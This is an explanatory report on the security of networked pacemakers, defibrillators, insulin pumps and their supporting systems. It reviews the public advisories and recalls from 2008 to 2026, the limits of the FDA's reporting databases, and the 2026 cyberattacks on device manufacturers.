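# Networked medical implants and the risk from autonomous AI agents

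## What networked implants are and who assesses their security

A networked medical implant is a device inside the body that exchanges data by radio with equipment outside it, either directly or through a phone or a unit in the patient's home. Most treat or monitor the heart: pacemakers, defibrillators and small heart monitors. Nerve stimulators and brain implants increasingly exchange data this way too, as do insulin pumps, which people wear on the body. The term "bodily device" covers both implants and worn devices. A device's supporting systems are everything outside the body that it depends on, from the clinic's equipment to the manufacturer's servers.

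The radio link lets a clinic learn of a dangerous heart rhythm or a failing wire within a day or so instead of at the next appointment. It also gives outsiders a possible way in, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published notices about that problem since 2013. For most of that time, the outsider was a person with limited skill and patience. AI agents can now break into computer networks in security tests. These agents are AI models that plan and carry out many steps using software tools, with little or no human direction. How much they change the risk for someone with a pacemaker depends on how the devices work and who can do what to them.

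### The devices and the people who rely on them

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator can do the same, and it can also stop a dangerously fast rhythm with a burst of pacing or a shock. Some versions of both coordinate the beating of a failing heart. Usually, a generator sits under the skin of the upper chest, and wires called leads run from it into the heart. According to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2025), the generator contains the battery, capacitors, rhythm-sensing parts and software. Leadless pacemakers have no wires and sit inside the heart. An insertable heart monitor, or loop recorder, only records the rhythm, so an attacker who tampered with one could mislead a doctor but could not shock the patient with it.

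Insulin pumps carry a different kind of risk because they act all day. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates the dose, and the pump raises delivery after a meal or cuts it off when glucose falls too fast. A false reading can therefore do as much harm as a false command. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious within hours.

Nerve and brain stimulators deliver electrical pulses to the spinal cord to treat chronic pain, or deep in the brain to treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve. Clinicians can now adjust implants such as pacemakers and stimulators by radio, without further surgery (Deb, Lupu and colleagues, 2025, *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)*). Brain-computer interfaces record the brain's activity so that software can turn it into words or the movement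 of a cursor, mostly for people with paralysis in clinical trials. If the interface failed, these people could lose the ability to communicate.

The best counts of implant users are for heart devices, but they mostly cover operations per year rather than people living with a device. *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program* (Dhruva, Marunick and colleagues, 2025) gives a world total of more than 1.7 million heart devices a year, including loop recorders, while *Neoplasms arising at the CIED pocket* (2026) gives about 1.25 million. Sources for the United States differ more. A press release from the publisher Elsevier, *New Global Consensus Establishes Blueprint for Holistic Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Device Lead Management* (2026), gives an estimate of 800,000 for 2022, while the review of long-term complications gives "over 300,000". Growth alone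 is unlikely to explain that gap, and the two sources probably count different things.

Australian figures provide a check because all five manufacturers there supplied their data. Sheahen, O'hagan and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted 37,437 implantations in 2023, or 138.8 per 100,000 people. At that rate, the United States would have roughly 460,000 a year. In Europe, the median national rates are 739 pacemaker and 195 defibrillator implantations per million people each year, according to *Arrhythmia care in ESC member countries* (2025).

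Since a heart device lasts for years, the number of people living with one must be several times the number implanted each year. A 2017 FDA notice covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, all from one manufacturer. By rougher estimates, insulin pumps and nerve stimulators each have at least hundreds of thousands of users worldwide. Brain-computer interfaces have far fewer.

Most new heart devices in rich countries also come with remote monitoring, which sends recorded data from the patient's home to the clinic. In Australia, the share of new devices supplied with a transmitter for this purpose rose from 59.9% in 2019 to 84.7% in 2023. However, 15 of the 51 countries in the European survey had no remote monitoring service.

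### From the implant to the clinic

An implanted defibrillator senses the heart's rhythm, treats it according to its settings and records both the rhythm and the treatment. The most powerful device that connects to it is the programmer, which clinic staff use at the implantation and at follow-up visits. With it they can view the implant's data live, change how it treats the heart and install new software on it. That software comes from the manufacturer. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026), a review of FDA notices, describes programmers that receive it over the manufacturer's own network or from a company representative.

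At home, the patient has a monitor, often beside the bed, or a phone app that reads the implant's stored data and sends it over the internet or a phone network. Medtronic, a device maker, restricts its home monitors to reading, or "interrogating", compatible implants. The monitor's software can be updated without a clinic visit. In 2017, when Abbott patched security flaws in heart devices from St. Jude Medical, a company it had bought, the home monitor's patch installed automatically while the pacemaker's required a visit to a doctor's office, according to the Star Tribune's *Abbott Labs rolls out patch for St. Jude-made pacemakers*.

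The data then reach the manufacturer's servers, and clinic staff read them through a website called the clinic portal. Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Consensus Statement*, a guide from the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society, tell doctors to explain to patients that these servers are outside Japan. Clinics can use the portal to choose which events trigger an alert. One manufacturer's system does not let clinics switch off certain alerts about serious conditions, which helps protect against mistakes and intruders. Some checks still require the programmer, such as measuring how strong a pulse the heart needs when the device cannot test this itself.

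For heart implants, the usual division of powers looks like this:

| Part | Implant data | Treatment settings | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Reads live and stored data | Changes them | Installs updates on the implant |
| Home monitor or phone app | Reads stored data | No access | Receives its own updates |
| Manufacturer's servers | Store the data | No access | Supply updates to monitors and programmers |
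| Clinic portal | Displays the data | No access; sets alerts and schedules | No role |

The third column matters most for the patient's body, and its entries are less clear-cut than they used to be. As recently as 2019, according to *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, reprogramming any heart implant required a trained person at the bedside. In *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Prasad, Tietz and colleagues (2026), some of them employees of the manufacturer Biotronik, describe a system that lets a company representative operate a clinic's programmer remotely from a phone, tablet or computer. American clinics ran 38,943 such sessions between April 2022 and April 2025, and the representative had control of the programmer in 93% of them.

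The patient is still in a medical facility, where a clinician can take back control at any time. The company recorded no adverse outcomes, but it did not track problems such as dropped connections, or how often a session ended in a change of settings. Patients benefit greatly from not having to travel, but control over treatment now sometimes passes across a network, which enlarges the attack surface (the points where an unauthorised party could try to influence a system).

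In *2024 HRS perspective on advancing workflows for CIED remote monitoring*, Slotwiner, Serwer and colleagues (2024) also list hospital record systems and data platforms run by outside companies among the parts of a modern heart-device service. They want two-way links between all of these parts so that clinics don't have to copy data by hand. The new links would mostly carry records and schedules, so a break-in there would more likely corrupt what doctors see than alter the implant.

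Insulin pumps have no such clear division. The wearer changes the treatment several times a day, often wirelessly, and the pump may take readings from a separate sensor. Deb and colleagues have heard of caregivers, presumably well-meaning, who give insulin remotely through phone apps that the manufacturer never approved.

### Vulnerabilities, advisories, scores and recalls

The table shows the actions that designers permit, and a vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone go beyond them. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019) describes a group of defibrillators whose radio link lacked encryption and could not check who was sending commands or whether they were authorized. Someone close to an active device could have gained access to the implant, the monitor or the programmer. Exploitability is how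 easily someone could use a vulnerability, given the access, skill and conditions it requires. The need to be nearby lowered it considerably in the 2019 case.

That FDA notice is an advisory, a public notice in which an authority or manufacturer describes a vulnerability and what to do about it. A good advisory gives specific instructions. In this one, FDA listed the affected models, said it knew of no patient harm, told patients to keep their home monitors plugged in, and advised doctors against replacing implants just as a precaution.

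Advisories often carry a severity score, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how an attacker could reach a flaw, what privileges or help they would need, and how far they could expose data, alter it or shut the system down. The base score does not account for harm to the patient. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on a network read all of a system's data scores 7.5, and so does one that lets anyone on the network halt the system, even if that system is keeping a patient's heart beating.

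The word "recall" misleads many patients. It means the correction or removal of a marketed device, and the correction can be a software update. FDA classed the 2017 pacemaker update as a recall, but both FDA and Abbott advised against removing the devices in the notice, which CenterWatch reprinted as *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. The term still covers this sort of repair. In April 2026, the Heart Rhythm Society's *Fellows-in-Training and Early Career Physician Council* page listed a correction to a family of Boston Scientific pacemakers that came with a software update.

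### Constraints on implant security

The 2017 update shows why pacemakers can't be updated as routinely as laptops. The patient had to attend in person, and the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute for the roughly three minutes the update took. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer expected 0.161% of devices to fall back to the old software, 0.023% to lose their settings and 0.003% to stop working. Across 465,000 pacemakers, that comes to about 750 failed installations, just over 100 lost settings and 14 complete failures. Nobody had reported any patient harmed through the flaw that the update fixed. Installing it was therefore a medical decision, which FDA left to doctors and patients to make case by case, with extra precautions for people whose hearts depend on constant pacing.

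Implants also have limited power, because one sealed battery runs the heart treatment, the radio and the security software. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (2026) warns that encryption can drastically shorten battery life in pacemakers and insulin pumps, and Slotwiner and colleagues note that extra routine transmissions may also wear a battery down. An attacker could therefore do harm by draining the battery, without changing any settings. The FDA listed rapid battery depletion among the possible results of the 2017 flaws.

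A heart implant commonly stays in place for around a decade, sometimes longer, so a device implanted this year has to withstand attacks in the late 2030s. Many will become legacy devices before then, meaning devices still in use that can't reasonably be protected against current threats. Replacing an implant requires an operation, and the most common complications of implanting heart devices, which include a perforated heart and blood clots in the veins, each occur in up to 6% of cases. Devices outside the body can be replaced without surgery. When the FDA learned in 2019 of security risks in certain older insulin pumps, it recommended that patients switch to newer models.

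Disconnecting implants would also take away the benefits of remote monitoring. Watanabe and colleagues review a trial in which doctors acted on rhythm problems a median of one day after onset in remotely monitored patients, compared with 35.5 days in patients who came in for checks. In another trial, the rate of needless shocks over 27 months was 5.0% with remote monitoring and 10.4% without it. In 2019, FDA judged that these benefits outweighed the practical risk of an attack.

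Designers also have to allow for emergency access. A patient may collapse far from home, and clinicians who have never met them may have to read or change the implant at once, so a lock that only the patient's own clinic can open could be fatal.

### Who has to decide what

The manufacturer is the first to assess an implant's security and knows the most about the device. It chooses the protections in the design, judges whether a reported flaw is real and how exploitable it is, and builds the repair. It also has to know what software its products contain. In December 2021, a serious flaw came to light in Log4j, software that many programs use to keep logs, and FDA asked device makers to find out whether they were affected. A company with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of all the software components in a device, can answer that in an afternoon. Outsiders often start the process,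 as when an independent research firm found the St. Jude flaws in 2016.

The regulator decides whether an implant's protections are good enough for sale and, later, whether a repair is good enough to go into patients. FDA reviewed the claims about the St. Jude pacemakers itself, confirmed them, and approved the update on 23 August 2017, six days before it became available. Since March 2023, section 524B of US device law has set security requirements for "cyber devices", a class of connectable products that contain software. Once a device is on the market, FDA mainly assesses whether a vulnerability poses an "uncontrolled risk", meaning an unacceptable remaining risk of patient harm because protections are insufficient. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies carry out most of the checks before sale.

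Hospitals and device clinics make decisions that neither of the others can. FDA's *Cybersecurity* page says they are responsible for the security of their own networks, and the 2019 notice added that they should keep control of their programmers at all times. They also decide, patient by patient, whether an update is worth its risk. To do that, they need to know who has which device, which is hard when patients move between hospitals. Few health systems have anything comparable to the central register of the US Veterans Health Administration. Its 122 heart-device clinics must enter every patient in the register, which automatically checks each device against new recalls. In 2024, staff reviewed transmissions from 68,967 patients.

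Few clinics have spare staff either. Remote monitoring already takes up 30.2% of the workload at the clinics Sheahen and colleagues surveyed, and 33 of the 40 that answered a question about alerts check them on weekdays only. Manufacturers fill part of the gap, and in Australia they monitor alerts year-round. Industry sources told Sheahen and colleagues that manufacturers support more than 55% of remote monitoring accounts there, so the company that made the implant often helps run the service that would first detect a problem with it. Sheahen and colleagues found signs that accountability was unclear among clinics, cardiologists and manufacturers.

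## Reviewing the vulnerabilities and recalls made public so far

No single source lists every public disclosure about the security of medical implants. The FDA lists 18 cybersecurity notices from June 2013 to January 2025. Seven concern named heart devices, insulin pumps or the equipment that connects to them, and an eighth concerns flaws in Bluetooth software that some such devices may contain. The other ten cover hospital equipment, laboratory instruments or general-purpose software. Several disclosures about implants are missing from the list because only the manufacturer or CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published them. The most recent finding, from October 2026, is in a master's thesis.

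### Heart devices, 2008 to 2019

The record starts with a laboratory experiment that Daniel Halperin, Thomas Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues published in 2008 as *Pacemakers and implantable cardiac defibrillators*. Researchers still cite it, as in *How secure are our IoMT devices*, an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The team communicated by radio, without authorisation, with a defibrillator that did not check who was sending it commands. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) noted that someone could in theory use such access to interfere with treatment. The team worked at very close range, on a device that was not in a patient, and no recall followed. They proposed protections that would draw no power from the implant's battery.

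In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that St. Jude Medical's heart devices and home transmitters were insecure. A security company, MedSec, had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec stood to share the profit. St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan then questioned one piece of the evidence, an apparent device crash, which they thought could have a harmless explanation.

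In January 2017, FDA confirmed that weaknesses in the home transmitter could let an unauthorised person access the implant and change its settings, drain its battery, or cause wrong pacing or shocks. The people who reported the weaknesses had a financial motive, which had made their claims easy to dismiss, and some of the details were shaky, but their central claim was right. FDA told patients to keep the transmitter plugged in and connected, because St. Jude's patch would install itself over that connection, and to keep going to their normal appointments. It knew of no harm to any patient.

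That patch repaired the transmitter but did not change the implants. The August 2017 pacemaker update made the pacemaker reject any equipment that could not prove it was authorised. Installing the update carried small risks. Until then, someone near the patient with suitable equipment might have changed the device's programming. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* gives a total of about 750,000 affected pacemakers, including those outside the United States.

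Abbott extended the repair to the St. Jude defibrillators in April 2018, in a notice that also covered a battery fault. According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, Vidya Menon's review of FDA notices, clusters of lithium could form in the battery and create an abnormal electrical connection. The battery could then drain quickly and leave the device unable to pace or shock, which could kill the patient. The new software closed the security gap and made the device vibrate when it detected a sudden drain. Doctors could switch off the radio in defibrillators that could not accept the update. The battery fault came to light through devices that had failed, whereas researchers found the security gap by looking for it.

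In October 2018, FDA approved an update that blocked certain Medtronic implant programmers from the company's software update network. Two outside researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, had found that these programmers did not verify their connection to the network before downloading software, so an intruder on that connection could have changed how a programmer worked. After the change, only a company representative could deliver updates to the affected programmers. Patients had nothing to install. FDA asked for prompt reports of any adverse events.

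The Medtronic notice of March 2019 concerned the unprotected radio link itself, which an attacker could exploit only from close by. The flaw received a severity score near the top of the scale. Researchers at the universities of Leuven and Birmingham were among those who found it, and some of them had published a paper in 2016 on the insecurity of the latest defibrillators. Medtronic had no patch ready when the notice came out, so clinics were first advised to run their programmers on well-managed networks, and patients to use only home monitors that came from their doctor or the manufacturer.

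### Insulin pumps

The insulin pump cases involve the same manufacturer but took much longer to develop. In 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with type 1 diabetes, showed that he could interfere with his own pump. In June 2019, the FDA warned about Medtronic's older MiniMed pumps, and CISA's bulletin credited Radcliffe as one of several finders. Someone nearby could connect to those pumps by radio and change their settings. Too much insulin is dangerous, and so is too little, which can cause ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids in the blood.

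No software update could fix these pumps, so Medtronic's recall of 11 models meant replacing them. FDA told patients that until the new pump arrived, they should keep the old one and everything connected to it under their own control, keep its serial number private, pay attention to its alarms and check their glucose often. This advice puts the burden of detection on patients, but it is reasonable because a person who checks their glucose often will notice a bad dose whether an attacker or an ordinary fault caused it.

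FDA's September 2022 notice on the MiniMed 600 series insulin pumps described a vulnerability that was harder to exploit. These pumps exchange data with a glucose sensor, a blood glucose meter and a USB device for uploading records. An unauthorised person would have had to be nearby while the user was pairing the pump with another component. An attack could still have caused the wrong dose of insulin. Medtronic sent users an "urgent medical device correction" with instructions that included pairing the devices somewhere private. FDA did not credit an outside party with finding the vulnerability and reported no injuries.

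A pump normally spends little of its working life pairing, so the 2022 flaw's pairing requirement reduces exposure far more than the requirement that the attacker be nearby. A reviewer should read the attack conditions in a notice first. In FDA notices, "remote" often means only that the attacker need not touch the device. Menon's table of these notices describes the 2019 pump flaw as "unauthorized remote access", which readers could take to mean an attacker on another continent.

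### Shared software

Each case so far involved one manufacturer's flawed design. SweynTooth, named by researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a set of 12 flaws in the software that comes with several companies' Bluetooth Low Energy chips. Device makers buy these chips to give their products a low-power wireless link. Depending on the flaw, someone within radio range could make a device stop working or bypass its security to reach restricted functions.

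FDA's March 2020 notice on the SweynTooth flaws could not list the affected devices because nobody yet knew which they were. The American Hospital Association's bulletin *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices* mentions pacemakers, glucose monitors and ultrasound equipment as possibly affected. Some chip makers had released patches but could not send them directly to pacemakers. Each device manufacturer had to find out whether it used an affected chip, test the patch in its own product, and then get it to patients. Biotronik's *Press Releases and Statements* includes a statement from the day after FDA's notice, in which the company repeated that FDA knew of no confirmed adverse events and that software for exploiting the flaws existed.

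Four other FDA notices follow the same pattern. In October 2019 FDA warned about URGENT/11, a set of 11 flaws that a security firm had found in networking software. Many medical devices still contained the software even though its original vendor had stopped supporting it. BlackBerry disclosed a flaw in its QNX operating system in 2021, and a flaw in Log4j was disclosed that December. In March 2022 FDA warned about flaws in Axeda, a program that lets technicians operate equipment over the internet and that many manufacturers had built into their products. FDA did not name an implant in any of these notices.

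### Home monitors, clinic portals and the 2026 pacemaker study

Since 2020 most public findings about heart devices have concerned the systems that support them, and FDA's list contains none of these findings. CISA's *BIOTRONIK CardioMessenger II* covers a home monitor in which Guillaume Bour, Anniken Wium Lie and Marie Moe found several weaknesses. One was in how the monitor stored passwords, and exploiting it required physical access to the monitor. CISA rated that flaw's severity 4.6 out of 10. Biotronik told CISA that it would not issue an update and relied instead on protections elsewhere in the system.

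Biotronik defended its decision not to patch the monitor. Its *Vulnerability disclosure CardioMessenger II* states that no past or current model can change what an implant senses or how it treats the heart, and that the company deliberately designed the monitor that way. The researchers agreed that harm to patients was "very unlikely". This is a strong defence where the implant is concerned but a weaker one for the patient's data, since CISA's score for the password flaw came entirely from the loss of confidentiality.

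Medtronic, by contrast, patched the vulnerabilities that an outside researcher found in two models of its MyCareLink heart-device monitor. It disclosed them in July 2025 (Medtronic, 2025) and had released the last of the security updates by May 2026, about ten months later. These vulnerabilities were also useful mainly to someone with access to the monitor itself, and patients were again advised to keep the monitor plugged in and under their control.

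Medtronic found its next set of flaws by inviting outsiders at a security conference to attack a copy of CareLink, its clinic portal. The copy was separate from the live service, so the attacks put nobody's care at risk. Medtronic (2025) reported in December that the outsiders had found four vulnerabilities and that a new release had fixed them all. Clinics and patients did not have to do anything. This is about as easy as a disclosure can be, partly because the flawed software ran on Medtronic's own servers and partly because the company had invited the people who found the flaws.

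The latest case concerns the implant itself. *Hacket pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026), an October article on the Norwegian technology site Digi, reports that two master's students, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, took control of a Biotronik pacemaker. The device had once been implanted in Marie Moe, the security researcher who helped find the flaws in the company's home monitor. The students got around the limits in the manufacturer's software and ran code of their own choosing on the pacemaker. Alinejad told Digi that a person with the right equipment could control one. When the article appeared, the university had not yet graded their thesis.

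This finding is more serious in kind than most of the others because a person who can run their own code on an implant may not be limited to the functions its designers built in, as someone who can only send unauthorised commands is. However, the students studied a pacemaker on the bench that was no longer in use. This does not establish how near an attacker would have to be to a patient, how long they would need or whether newer models share the weakness. Jørgenrud reported no harm to any patient.

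Biotronik has responded to similar research before. When two other students, Anders Been Wilhelmsen and Eivind Skjelmo Kristiansen, published a thesis on the security of its ICS 3000 programmer, Biotronik pointed out that it had distributed the programmers between 2001 and 2012 and that the thesis covered their software, not their hardware. The programmers' age is a fair point about new sales but a weaker one about patients, since clinics can keep using a programmer for years after the last one ships, and a pacemaker stays in the chest until its battery runs down. The argument that worked for the home monitor, that the equipment has no power over treatment, does not apply to a finding about the pacemaker itself.

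Nerve stimulators, cochlear implants and brain-computer interfaces have no entry on FDA's list, but that is weak evidence of security for devices with few users and few testers. Research on brain interfaces has so far mostly analysed what could go wrong. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, want regulators to require strong authentication and a way to update the devices without surgery, and they advise keeping network connections to a minimum. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) identifies an actual weakness in products on sale, though in headsets and other wearables rather than implants. Many of these lack the hardware and software checks that confirm a device is running the manufacturer's own code. The methods for these checks are well established, but manufacturers do not apply them consistently.

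### Recurring weaknesses

The most common problem in these cases is missing authentication, meaning that the device does not check who is communicating with it. It appears in the 2008 defibrillator, the St. Jude pacemakers, the Medtronic radio link and the older insulin pumps. The problem is not limited to implants. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of 140 government vulnerability records from 1999 to 2018 that were potentially related to medical devices. The most frequent faults included poor handling of passwords and authentication, weak access control, and programming errors that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. Insulin pumps were among the affected devices, and working methods of exploiting 18 of the vulnerabilities were publicly available.

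Manufacturers left authentication out of many of these devices because, at the time, communicating with an implant took specialised equipment that only clinics had. Authentication would also have used battery power and could have delayed access in an emergency. These reasons are a weaker justification for omitting it from new devices. The 2017 pacemaker update added authorisation to devices already implanted in patients, so their hardware could support it.

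Unencrypted communication often goes with missing authentication, as in the 2019 Medtronic link. Missing encryption lets a listener read a patient's data, while missing authentication may let a stranger command the implant. An implant could encrypt everything it transmits and still accept commands from an unauthorized sender, so a reviewer who reads in a submission that "all communications are encrypted" still has to ask how the implant verifies who is sending commands.

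Weak update checks are less frequent, but they can affect many devices at once. Six years before the Medtronic programmer notice, Kramer and colleagues warned that software repairs could create new risks if nobody protected the way they were delivered. They reviewed 523 recalls from 2002 to 2010 that were attributed to software. In 428 of them the recall notice mentioned a software upgrade, but only 258 described how to install it. The 2018 flaw was in the delivery route, between the manufacturer's update network and the programmer.

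Five of FDA's 18 notices concern flaws in shared components: SweynTooth, URGENT/11, QNX, Log4j and Axeda. These are harder to deal with than flaws in a manufacturer's own code because the patch has to come from the component's supplier, which, unlike the manufacturer, doesn't know which patients depend on the component.

Between 2017 and 2025, eleven notices covered implants, insulin pumps or their supporting systems, counting SweynTooth and the three that FDA did not list. In six, the attacker had to be within radio range. In another two, the attacker had to have the home monitor or be close to it. In the remaining three, the attacker did not have to be nearby. All three concerned supporting systems: the St. Jude transmitter, the Medtronic programmers' update network and the CareLink web system.

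The three vulnerabilities that could be exploited remotely were also the easiest to fix. The transmitter updated automatically, FDA approved an update that took the programmers off the network, and Medtronic changed CareLink on its own servers. The older insulin pumps, which could be attacked only from close by, had to be replaced one at a time. A remote connection that exposes a device to attackers also lets the manufacturer fix it. Devices that can be attacked only from nearby are harder to attack but usually slower to fix, so a low risk to an implant can persist for years after a higher risk to a server has been removed.

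Eleven notices are too few for the proportions to mean much. Researchers also choose what to study partly by what they can buy or borrow, and a second-hand home monitor is easier to get than a manufacturer's server. On the FDA's list, all seven notices about specific bodily devices and their equipment concern products of Medtronic or of St. Jude and Abbott. That could reflect the companies' designs, their market share or the interests of a few research teams, so it is not evidence that other companies' devices are safer.

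### What the databases count

Individual notices depend on someone looking for a flaw. The FDA also runs two databases that should, in principle, catch security problems as they happen. One contains recalls recorded by manufacturers and the FDA. The other, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), contains reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions. Manufacturers and hospitals must file these reports, and patients and clinicians may also file them.

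Kramer and colleagues, including two researchers from the 2008 defibrillator study, tested how well these sources detect security problems. They first reviewed FDA's weekly enforcement reports from January 2009 to May 2011 and found 1,845 device recalls. About a third (605) involved devices containing computers, and 241 involved permanent implants. Just over 30 recalled devices could communicate wirelessly, and a similar number stored patient data. Mechanical problems caused half of all the recalls and software problems 15%.

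The researchers then searched the recall database for the word "security" and found one recall, of a radiation therapy system in which people without the right permissions could reach a settings panel. A search for "privacy" found none. In MAUDE, the staff who file reports choose from nearly 1,000 terms for the type of problem, only three of which related to security or privacy. The researchers read all nine reports filed under those three terms between 2000 and 2011. Four were filed under "computer system security" but concerned a powered wheelchair, two hip implants and a knee implant, and had nothing to do with computer security. The only relevant report of the nine described a heart patient whose remote monitoring data had reached a medical practice in another state that was no longer treating the patient.

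Roughly a decade of records contained one privacy slip and one permissions fault. But the same paper also describes hundreds of confirmed reports from that time of ordinary computer viruses infecting medical devices in radiology departments, heart-catheter laboratories and sleep clinics. Individual hospitals had records of these infections, but FDA's databases had almost none, so the databases would probably miss a few deliberate infections too.

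In July 2011, a member of the team also tested the reporting system by submitting a report of a software vulnerability in an automated external defibrillator, the kind that hangs on the wall in public buildings. The report took nine months to appear in MAUDE. Kramer and colleagues contrasted this delay with ordinary computer flaws, which can be exploited around the world within hours of being discovered.

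These findings are 14 years old, and FDA has since built a cybersecurity programme, so the details will have changed, but the basic limits remain. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that MAUDE's entries can be incomplete or inaccurate, and that under-reporting rules out using it to estimate how common any type of event is. More than 90% of the reports in Kramer and colleagues' period came from manufacturers, who can only report what someone has told them. In one of the misfiled hip reports, the manufacturer could not draw conclusions because nobody had returned the implant. An attack that looked like a malfunction could also end with no device to examine and a report in the wrong category.

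Vulnerability databases record flaws that somebody found, whether or not anyone used them. Mitra and colleagues cite a count of 993 vulnerabilities across 966 medical products from 117 companies, 160 of them with publicly available exploits. Three-quarters of the 993 were in health IT applications, such as the software hospitals use to store records and images, rather than in devices attached to patients. The count rises when researchers become interested in a product, so a manufacturer that invites outside researchers to a conference will look worse than one that ignores them.

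Menon's review of FDA notices has a similar problem. It rates 17 of the 18 as high severity, so readers can't tell urgent notices from routine ones. It also finds a notable increase in notices over time. Eleven of the 18 do date from 2019 to 2022, but FDA then issued none in 2023 or 2024, one in January 2025 (about Contec patient monitors), and none in the following year and a half. Medtronic's bulletins show that flaws were still turning up, so the drop in FDA notices has more to do with who publishes than with what researchers are finding. FDA may now prefer to leave routine cases to CISA and the manufacturers, although it has not said so.

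### FDA's statement that it knows of no harm

At the head of its list, FDA states that in each case it is not aware of any patient injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents, or of anyone having "purposely targeted" a particular device or system in clinical use. It adds that the vulnerabilities, if left unrepaired, could let unauthorised people issue commands to devices and so harm patients. The journalists Lager and Lichtsteiner (2025) also looked for real-world hacks on implants and wrote in *Heart implants*, a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that none were known.

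It is reasonable to conclude that no one has attacked many patients at once through their implants. The St. Jude and Medtronic flaws affected large numbers of people for years, in some cases after the flaws were public, so anyone who wanted to cause a disaster had the chance. Such an attack would have been hard to miss, because clinics would have seen clusters of unusual treatment in the data that implants transmit, and manufacturers would have seen the same pattern across clinics.

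The evidence about single patients is much thinner. Deb and colleagues note that a seized ventilator motor does immediate, visible harm, whereas tampering can delay the harm or hide its cause. In its 2020 notice on GE hospital monitoring equipment, the FDA warned that an attack might go unnoticed because it could look like normal network traffic. A pacemaker patient who dies suddenly at home usually has heart disease that explains the death, so doctors have little reason to suspect anything else. Even if they examined the implant, it might have no record of who had connected to it.

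The absence of known attacks is much stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a handful of attacks, because investigators may not recognise every attack. If they recognise each one with probability *p*, the chance that *n* separate attacks all go unrecognised is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they would recognise one in ten, there is about a 5% chance that 28 attacks would all go unrecognised. If they would recognise only one in a hundred, the same is true of about 300 attacks. Nobody has measured *p*, and these numbers are no reason to think that hidden attacks have occurred. Few people have a motive to kill in this way when simpler methods exist.

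FDA's wording also covers only the cases on its own list, which leaves out the home monitors and web systems that only CISA or the manufacturers have written about. It describes the past, when an attacker had to be a skilled person willing to spend weeks on one model of device. And it concerns devices in clinical use, not the manufacturers' own computers. The Log4j entry on the same page reports active, widespread exploitation across various industries, with no confirmed adverse events affecting medical devices. Criminals were using that flaw to break into companies' computers, and device manufacturers run the same kinds of computers as other companies.

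## Checking what attacks on device makers have disrupted

In 2026 attackers broke into the computers of one device maker after another. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, had seen few such cases in the years before. The attacks stopped two large companies from making and shipping products and exposed patients' personal data at others. For two weeks they also kept clinics from enrolling patients with new Boston Scientific heart devices in remote monitoring. There is no public sign that any implant malfunctioned as a result of the attacks.

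### The companies and what attackers reached

Boston Scientific appears twice in this table because it suffered two separate attacks.

| Company | What the attackers reached | What stopped working | Effect on devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stryker, March | Its Microsoft systems worldwide | Ordering, shipping and manufacturing | None reported |
| Intuitive Surgical, March | Employee and customer data | Nothing reported | None reported |
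| Medtronic, April | Corporate network, including patient data | Nothing, according to the company | None, according to the company |
| Boston Scientific, May | Cloud business applications, including personal and medical data | Nothing, according to the company | None, according to the company |
| Boston Scientific, August | Internal systems on its own sites | Manufacturing, shipping and new monitoring enrolments | Implants kept working; new ones could not join remote monitoring |
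| Abbott and iRhythm | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| AdaptHealth and Cook Medical | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Stryker makes joint replacements and hospital equipment. Its outage lasted for weeks and hurt its first-quarter results, and the company was still recovering in July. Beaird reported in *Stryker Cyberattack Disrupts Network, Highlights Healthcare Supply Chain Risks* that Stryker had found no evidence of ransomware, the software criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. A group that security experts believe has links to Iran claimed the attack. An attacker's motive affects the risk to patients, because someone who wants disruption for its own sake has less reason than an extortionist to avoid harming people.

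Intuitive, which makes surgical robots, disclosed its attack days after Stryker's. Someone had used phishing, meaning deceptive messages, to get at the data.

Medtronic made many of the heart devices and insulin pumps with publicly recorded vulnerabilities. An intruder had access to its corporate network from 13 to 19 April, although the company detected the intrusion on 15 April, according to SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026). The exposed data included names, Social Security numbers and health information that Medtronic had collected for product updates and to comply with regulations. Device makers cannot easily stop collecting such data, because they need to know whom to contact about a recall. ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group, claimed to have taken more than nine million records, then removed its listing. Medtronic has not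 confirmed that figure or named an attacker.

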